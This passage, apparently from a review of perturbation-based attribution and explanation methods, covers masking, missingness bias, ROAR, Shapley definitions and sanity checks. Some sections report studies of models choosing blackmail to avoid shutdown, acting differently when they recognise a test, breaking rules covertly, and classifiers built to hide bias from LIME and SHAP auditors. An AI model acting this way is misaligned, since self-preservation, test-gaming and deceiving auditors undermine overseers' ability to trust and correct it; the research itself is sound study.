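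They also built 1,987 questions about computer security, each with three passages from documents the model had trained on and three from documents it had never seen. None of the methods produced scores that reliably distinguished the two kinds of passage.

Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure, because the passage supports the answer just as well after the extra training. That is a reasonable standard for a citation tool, since readers need the passage to check the answer. But a low score can still correctly measure what the output depends on, because a model that has learned the fact depends less on the document. The low score does not prove that the passage is irrelevant.

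A passive method can instead estimate which source the model used in the same case. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When known facts came with unrelated passages, the probes attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When memory and context were each enough to produce the answer, they attributed 87.1% to the context. Removing the passage in such a case might not change the answer, because the model could still produce it from memory, but the probe may still be right that the model used the passage. However, the probes performed worse when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage.

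Asking the model where its answer came from is not a substitute for removing the document. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested this by intervening inside four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A language model stores results for each token in a cache, which it consults when it processes later tokens. The researchers changed or deleted the cached results for the document after a model had answered a question but before they asked for its source. This never changed the source the model reported.

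They then took two runs with identical questions and answers and copied the cached results for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report that could change did, and matched the run the copy came from, although the document was unchanged. The model evidently bases its report on traces left in the question and answer and doesn't use the document again. Those traces may well record the true source, since Afendulev and colleagues found that manipulating the same directions while the model was writing its answer also affected which source it used, though less strongly. But a report that stays the same when the document's cached results are gone can't show whether the answer would have changed without the document.

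## Does an altered input still show the model's ordinary behaviour?

Most attribution methods compare a model's output with and without some part of the input. Few networks can accept an input with a missing part, so the researcher has to replace that part with something, and the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output then falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar replacement.

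Yi and colleagues describe a classifier that gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.44 for "ptarmigan". The probability fell to 0.19 when they replaced part of the bird with random noise, and to 0.16 when they replaced part of the background instead, so an attribution map would mark the background as slightly more important than the bird. They blame the noise, because filling background patches with realistic content hardly changed the output. But a realistic filler also restores some of the information that the noise removed, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of adding noise from the effect of losing information.

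### Five ways to fill a gap in a recording

Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, measured how much explanations depend on the filler. They studied a network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts of music from a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the loudness of each pitch at each moment. They cut each spectrogram into ten time segments or ten pitch bands, applied a version of LIME, and noted the three parts with the largest weights. The table shows the result for one excerpt, to which the network gave a 0.915 probability of singing. The segments are numbered 0 to 9.

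| Filler | Three most influential segments |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 4, 3 |
| Lowest value in the dataset | 4, 7, 2 |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 5, 4, 2 |
| Average value in the excerpt | 5, 7, 8 |
| Random noise | 1, 8, 2 |

No segment appears in every row, and the same was true of seven of the eight excerpts they list. Chance variation in LIME's sampling explains little of this, because they used 70,000 altered copies per explanation, and repeated runs with the same filler mostly agreed, except when the filler was the lowest value in the dataset. Ten segments allow only 1,024 combinations, so running each combination once would have removed the sampling variation.

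These spectrograms contain both negative and positive numbers, so zero is a middling loudness rather than silence, and using it as a replacement value can make a quiet passage louder. This probably explains why the explanations with zero were closest to those with the excerpt's average.

To choose between the fillers, Mishra and colleagues built 656 excerpts with singing in exactly three of the ten segments and checked whether the explanations found those three.

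| Filler | All three found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Average value in the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
| Guessing | 0.8% | 18% |

All four fillers did much better than guessing, so the explanations aren't arbitrary even though they disagree. However, the test assumes that the network detects singing from the singing itself. If the network relied on something else, such as a change in the accompaniment, the most accurate filler would score badly. Choosing the filler that gives the expected answer could then hide the fault that the explanation should reveal.

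### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term "missingness bias" for distortions caused by how a researcher removes part of an input. They covered small square patches of photographs in black and had ResNet-50 classify the results. It labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on whether they had covered random patches, the most important ones or the least important ones. When they covered a random half of every photograph in a large set, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

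"Crossword puzzle" is a sensible description of a picture full of black squares. The network responded to the black filler as part of the picture, whereas LIME treats the covered squares as absent.

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a token and can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can leave out a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. With this method, a small vision transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that leaving out tokens causes no missingness bias at all. That seems too strong, because an ordinary vision transformer is trained on complete images, and half an image differs from those even without black squares.

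Jain and colleagues also ran LIME with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones. The vision transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because leaving out tokens involves no colour. They got better evidence by removing the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counting how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, removing the regions ranked highest by LIME's explanation of that network changed predictions about as often as following a random explanation. For the vision transformer, predictions changed faster when the regions were chosen by its own explanation than by explanations made for other networks.

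The bias can matter in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on altered and on ordinary inputs:

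bias = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

where q_c is the share of altered inputs assigned to class c, and p_c is the share of ordinary inputs. If a classifier finds tumours in half of all ordinary scans but in only a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

This number is a rough guide. It is zero if masking switches ten predictions from tumour to healthy and ten from healthy to tumour, since the share of each stays the same. It can also be above zero when the model answers sensibly. If 60% of patients are healthy and the whole scan is black, the best guess is always "healthy", which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6), about 0.51.

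### Repairing the input or the output

One remedy is to fill the removed part of the image with something more realistic. Yi and colleagues trained a network to predict each 8 × 8 patch of an image from the 24 × 24 area around it. They sampled several plausible patches, ran the classifier on each version of the image and averaged the outputs. With this method, a patch gets a high score only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings. A bird's eye might get a low score because the rest of the head makes it easy to predict, even if the classifier depends heavily on it.

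Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that an image can look plausible and still lie outside the training distribution. They keep the ordinary fillers but give less weight to the classifier's outputs for the strangest images. They score each altered image by how closely its features match the nearest class, on a scale where an entirely grey image scores 0 and the original scores 1. They then multiply the classifier's output for each image by its score before combining the outputs into a map.

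Discounting makes most sense for methods that add up the outputs of many altered images, because strange images then count for less. In a simple before-and-after comparison, it would exaggerate the effect of the alteration. If covering a patch lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.8 and the altered image scores 0.5, multiplying the output by that score gives 0.4, so the apparent fall grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

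Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's output. They take the list of class scores z that the model gives for an altered input and replace it with

Wz + b,

where they choose the matrix W and the offsets b so that the corrected answer matches the model's own answer to the intact input. The model itself doesn't change. Fitting the correction is an optimisation problem without misleading local optima, and they fit a separate correction for each fraction of the input that is missing. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. It also improved LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan classifier, as measured by whether the parts they ranked highest were enough to preserve the prediction.

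Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial, and their results show that a simple correction can restore the balance between classes. But the correction replaces the original model's response to the altered input with something closer to an informed guess about how the model would have answered if nothing were missing.

### What an unfamiliar mask measures

Some researchers say that when a mask is one the model didn't see in training, we can't tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the mask was unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a given trained model there is no ambiguity about the cause, because the researcher replaced a word and the replacement changed the output. Asking what would have happened with a familiar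 mask means asking about a model with different training.

They object to unfamiliar masks for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. If the mask never appeared in that data, the model's response to it depends on other things, such as the random starting weights and the designer's choice of architecture and settings.

Their example is a model that learns to judge single words as positive or negative. To explain a judgement, the researcher replaces the word with a mask token and measures how far the output falls, so every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask. Suppose two networks train on the same words from different random starts, and both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, the word scores 0.45 in the first network and 0.05 in the second.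 The networks may agree on every real word, and nothing in the data favours either score.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from a text. They removed the same random words with each method and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming that a less familiar input causes a larger fall.

- **Mask token:** replace the word with a special token.
- **Attention mask:** keep the word in place but stop the rest of the network from using it.
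- **Deletion:** cut the word and close the gap.
- **Zero vector:** replace the word's embedding with zeros.
- **Sampling:** fill the gap with plausible words from another model and combine the predictions.

The mask token and the attention mask worked best. Deletion changes the positions of the remaining words, and in one comparison its accuracy was 4.7 points below the attention mask's. Sampling new words produces the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points below the best method. The gap may reflect a weakness of the test, because a plausible new word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer.

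### Training with masks

If the problem is that masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, a developer can train the model on them. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but 50 to 95% of its tokens missing. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on masked text rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of filler made almost no difference. Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit for ResNet-50 when they trained it on photographs with half the patches missing.

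Training with masks also changed the explanations. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues searched each passage for the words whose removal would most lower the model's confidence. The best search lowered confidence by an average of 73 percentage points in ordinary models and 48 in models trained with masks. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme.

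There may be a second reason for the smaller fall. Take the toy model y = a, in data where a and b are always equal. Training with masks adds examples in which a is missing, b is 1 and the correct answer is 1. To get these right, the model has to learn to use b whenever a is missing. Covering a will then no longer change the output, though it might have had a large effect before. The new explanation correctly describes the new model, but training with masks has made that model less dependent on any single input than the original was.

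This is no problem for a developer who trains a model with masks and then deploys that same model. But an auditor who wants to explain an existing model can't train a masked version and assume it works the same way.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, use retraining to test attribution methods. Their procedure is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

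1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means that the scores picked out more useful pixels.

ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

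In this test, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy gradient maps, did much better.

The main objection to ROAR is that it examines a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original model very probably used the removed pixels too. If accuracy does not fall, that is weaker evidence that the original model ignored them. Suppose the original model in the toy data is y = a, and an attribution method correctly gives all the credit to a. ROAR removes a and trains a new model, which learns to use b and makes no errors, so the correct explanation appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant inputs, so they remove several different fractions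 of the pixels to see where accuracy finally drops.

A method can also get a good ROAR result without explaining the model well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, neither of which used any information about a model. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were chosen at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle was removed. A rectangle can hide the whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves its outline visible.

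They then smoothed the maps from various attribution methods and ran ROAR again. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 150 of 162 comparisons. ROAR evidently gives better scores to maps with large connected regions, because removing them destroys more of the information in a photograph. A researcher who uses ROAR should therefore compare maps of similar smoothness, or at least report how random rectangles perform.

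### A language model trained to handle missing words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that is trained on masked text from the start. It learns to restore hidden tokens, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. For each block of training text, the training program picks a random masking rate between 0 and 1 and replaces that share of the tokens with a mask token. The training text therefore ranges from nearly complete to almost all masks, and the model learns to treat a mask as a sign that there is no information at that position.

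The researchers argue that a faithful attribution must meet two conditions. Its scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the altered input must be of a kind the model was trained on. Replacing a word with the mask token meets the second condition for Steerling but not for most other language models.

Steerling computes its input scores using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline, rather than by simply replacing words. The path runs from the mask's embedding to the real word's. In training, each position holds either a real token or a mask, never a mixture, so the model was trained on only the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one of states that the model was trained on. Masking each word outright would avoid this problem but would require one run per word.

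The paper's interpretability measurements concern another part of the system, which breaks down the output into contributions from human-readable concepts. They don't test whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a word. On benchmarks of general ability, Steerling came within about 10% of the average performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison covers the whole design, so it's unclear how much training with masks alone reduces performance.

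### Two meanings of a missing feature

The same problem underlies a long dispute over Shapley values, which depend on v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. Sarpong and Commey set out the two main definitions:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional value is the model's average output over real cases that share the known features. The interventional value is its average output when the researcher sets the known features and draws the others from the data as a whole, even if the resulting combination never occurs. The two values generally agree only if the features are independent of each other.

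Consider y = a at the input (1, 1), where a and b are always equal and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The average output is ½ with no features known and 1 with both known. With only a known, it is also 1 under either definition.

The definitions differ when only b is known. The average output is 1 when b is observed to be 1 but ½ when the researcher sets b to 1, so the conditional value is 1 and the interventional value is ½. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added.

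- **Conditional:** whichever feature comes first raises the average from ½ to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature gets ¼.
- **Interventional:** a raises the average by ½ in both orders and b adds nothing, so a gets ½ and b gets 0.

The conditional values thus assign half the credit to an input that the model does not use. The interventional values avoid this, but computing them requires running the model on (0, 1), which cannot occur in the data. The table gives the scores of a and b for all four toy models.

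| Model | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| y = a | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) |
| y = b | (¼, ¼) | (0, ½) |
| AND | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| OR | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

The conditional column must be the same for all four models, because it is calculated only from inputs that occur in the data, and the models agree on those inputs. In this respect, conditional Shapley values resemble a passive method. They describe how the model's output varies with the features in ordinary cases, but not which features the model uses.

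Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional definition because it gives a score of zero to an input that the algorithm ignores. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional definition in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They object to the use of impossible inputs, and they argue that interventional values can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute.

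Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and the two are closely related. Even if the model rejects most applicants from one ethnic group, the interventional score for ethnicity is zero, while the conditional score is not. Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. The interventional score measures whether the model uses ethnicity, and the conditional score measures whether its decisions vary with ethnicity in practice.

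Hugh Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the application. In lending, they prefer interventional values, since an applicant wants to know which changes would alter the model's decision. In biology, they prefer conditional values. If two genes rise and fall together, a model may use either of them more or less by accident, but a scientist looking for genes related to a disease wants to find both. Even in lending, interventional values describe a change to the numbers on the form, and don't account for the fact that someone who earns more will usually save more too.

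Chen and colleagues' position seems the most reasonable for ordinary use, but each choice has a practical weakness. Conditional values require an estimate of how the missing features vary with the known ones, and any error in that estimate affects the scores. To address this, Frye and colleagues propose either a generative model that fills in the missing features or a second network that learns v(S) directly.

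Interventional values can be manipulated. Qiu and colleagues describe earlier research in which LIME and SHAP gave explanations that made a biased classifier look harmless, because the altered inputs were unlike real data. Such a classifier can use a harmless rule on inputs that look artificial and a biased rule on real people. This is much like the circuit that made an image network respond differently to photographs and constructed pictures.

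Under the conditional definition, the output for a partial input is what one would expect given the parts that remain. Three of the earlier remedies bring the model's output closer to this: a realistic filler, a correction fitted to the model's outputs on intact inputs, and training with masks. They make the output less erratic, but they can also shift credit from an input the model uses to other inputs that predict it.

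### Hand-written and resampled reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out whether a step in the reasoning matters, a researcher can delete it or write a different one, then let the model continue. But the model might never have written the new sentence itself, and may treat it as a mistake to correct. (Optimised prompts are a more extreme case of text that no one would normally write.)

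Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use sentences from the model itself instead:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence in question.
2. Have the model write the next sentence again and continue to the end, many times.
3. Set aside the runs in which the new sentence means the same as the old one.
4. Compare the outcomes with those of runs that continue from the original sentence.

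The effect of the sentence s is

P(outcome | earlier text, s) − P(outcome | earlier text, s′),

where s′ stands for the replacements. If the model takes a certain action in 60 of 100 runs with the original sentence and in 55 of 100 with the replacements, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

In decision-making tasks, hand-written edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampled sentences, so a researcher who tried only hand-written edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning hardly matters. In another experiment, models in a fictional scenario could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did so, although a reader might well take such sentences for the motive.

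Removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model often comes back to it later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. Important planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

Resampling has trouble separating properties that tend to occur together, much as conditional Shapley values do. If a researcher selects the replacements that express doubt, those sentences may also be longer or more cautious, and any of these properties could change the outcome. The text before the sentence is identical in every run, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole sentence, but it can't isolate the effect of the doubt. A hand-written pair of sentences that differ in a single word isolates that word much better. Hand-written edits are also the only option for a step that the model would almost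 never write, such as a deliberate arithmetic error.

### Inputs that look like tests

An input can also be unusual in a way that a language model recognises. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

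A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act differently in one. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives some evidence that models do act differently. In a fictional blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation, so the statement may not have caused the choice. For example, the model might have been less likely to remark on tests in runs that were already heading towards blackmail.

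Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) went further in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by altering the models' reasoning. They found that awareness of a test made models less likely to break rules covertly, and that lack of awareness made them more likely to. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect, although the altered reasoning may be text that the model would not have produced.

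A model may also recognise a test without saying so, as the descriptions from natural language autoencoders suggested. This complicates comparisons between prompts, because two prompts meant to differ in one respect may also differ in how much they resemble a test. Suppose a researcher replaces a real company's name with "Acme Corp" to find out whether the name affects the model's advice. If the advice changes, the reason may be that "Acme Corp" appears mostly in made-up examples. Replacing one real company with another of the same size and industry would avoid this problem, and repeating the experiment with prompts from real users would show whether the effect occurs outside the researcher's scenarios.

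## Why do perturbation-based explanations disagree, and can they be tested?

Two attribution methods can rank the parts of an input in opposite orders even if they use the same baseline and both are computed correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending, where US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. A model estimates the log-odds that an applicant will default. Compared with an approved reference applicant, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

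| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter giving two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries if it used Shapley values, but credit history and heavy use if it used single replacement. Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant and the reference among the factors, while single replacement measures how much changing one factor would help. Single replacement can be less useful when factors overlap. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* credit history or heavy use was bad, replacing one alone would leave the penalty in place, so both would score 0, like the inputs of the OR model.

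Explanations can disagree even when the features don't interact. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (3, 5), which ranks x₂ first. The rankings differ because the gradient compares the effects of equal small changes in each feature, while Integrated Gradients divides the change in output from the baseline between the features.

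Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They recommend reporting these choices with the scores, since a feature that is relevant under one baseline can become irrelevant under another (*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, 2024).

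### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. All but one thought the scores themselves weren't comparable between methods.

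The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal records with seven features and a risk label for each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation between the explanations was negative for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but two random sets of five features from the seven would share 71% of their features on average.

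On COMPAS, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The linear example shows why, since in a linear model SmoothGrad equals the gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. At least some of the measured disagreement therefore arises because the methods compute different quantities, and doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

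For a text classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large patches and the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the difference in correlation could come from the methods, the size of the parts scored, or both.

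The researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know which to choose. Kernel SHAP was a popular choice.

Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. In the toy data, a always equals b, so one training run may produce the model y = a and the next y = b, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking must put a first for one model and b first for the other, so it isn't stable across training runs. A ranking with a and b tied is stable but not complete, because it doesn't put every pair in order.

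### Randomising the weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the new attribution map with the original at each stage. The method resembles the random-network tests of probes.

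Plain gradient maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the channels of the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. This method is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also hardly changed.

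In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so someone looking at the map might have thought the network recognised the digit.

Guided Backpropagation's maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with a single convolutional filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In an evenly coloured area, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map whatever the filter has learned.

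With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird in the test photograph remained visible in the map. Both methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), random gradients of (2, −1, 1, −3) give scores of (0, 0, 0.9, −2.4), and random gradients of (1, 3, −2, 2) give (0, 0, −1.8, 1.6). The signs are reversed, but a map that shows only the size of the scores marks the same two pixels both times. This is a good reason not to judge a map by whether it outlines the object, though it isn't quite a fault in Integrated Gradients, since a pixel that equals the baseline contributes nothing to the difference from the baseline.

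*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what the test shows about particular methods, having found that the results depend on the task and the images. If a photograph contains one object, a good map of a trained network and an edge map of a random one will both highlight that object. The study therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, the maps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and differed clearly from those of a random network, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

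Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The check cannot establish this. Passing rules out a map that ignores the weights, but the map may still misdescribe how the network uses them. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and printed the numbers as a map would pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every set of weights.

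### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

The randomisation test assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the user. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier but must let a regulator query it. They built classifiers that apply a biased rule to real cases and a harmless one to the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP create.

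The experiments used COMPAS, statistics about US communities and German loan applications. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the loan data. The table covers the tests in which the harmless rule used a single feature, and gives the share of held-out cases in which the deception moved the top score away from race or gender.

| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | SHAP version agrees with the biased rule on real cases |
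|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions aimed at LIME agreed with the biased rule on every real case. Deceiving SHAP was harder, and the classifier departed from the biased rule on 9 to 25% of real cases. When the harmless rule combined two features, the deception worked on only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, which spreads the credit over several features and can leave the sensitive one ranked highest.

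The deception also depends on how well the classifier recognises altered records. LIME still exposed the bias when recognition was poor, but became very vulnerable once recognition was fairly good. SHAP's explanations got worse more gradually as recognition improved. Classifiers designed to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

A regulator could also catch these classifiers without altering any inputs, because the company wants the biased rule to apply to real people, and so the bias is present in real decisions. On COMPAS, the biased rule labels all African American defendants high-risk, and no one else, so counting the decisions by race would reveal it. A subtler rule would be harder to catch this way, because a gap between groups might come from another feature, such as previous convictions. The regulator could then change only the race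 in real records, which produces inputs that are less unusual than those made by changing many features at random.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

Even an honest model can defeat an attribution method if the user asks the wrong question of the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study questions about small changes to an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

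- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that some of the baseline lies outside the small range in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough. A class is rich enough if it allows any behaviour of interest near the input and straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks do.

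A model f with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between or just beyond these points.

| Model | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at x = ½, then falls to 1 | 1 | output falls |
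| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½, then stays flat | 1 | no effect |
| Falls from 1 to ½ at x = ½, then rises to 1 | 0 | output rises |

Each model continues in the same direction after x = 1. The first three have the same score but behave differently near the input. The model in the last row behaves exactly like the steadily rising one near the input but has a different score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

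Suppose a user adopts some rule for turning scores into answers, such as "a positive score means that raising the feature helps". Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates of correct answers that the rule can guarantee for models of each kind, for instance falling and rising ones. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is what a coin toss achieves. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but it is narrower than that. The gradient isn't complete, and in the table it gives the right answer every time (1, −2, 0 and 1). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds at detecting sensitivity to a feature if the change is small enough.

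The guarantee is about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. The researchers therefore considered the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1 and for suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method was close to guessing.

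Shapley values still divide up the difference from the baseline, so these results don't make them meaningless, but reading them as predictions about nearby inputs is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. A value near zero can also result from averaging an effect that is positive in some combinations of rules and negative in others.

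Running the model on the changed inputs escapes the theorem altogether. To find out whether the output responds when a feature rises by up to δ, try n random values in that range and answer yes if any of them changes the output. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting a change of size ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% detection rate for ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 runs.

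### Scoring faithfulness

To test an explanation in a general way, researchers usually measure its faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation's scores imply.

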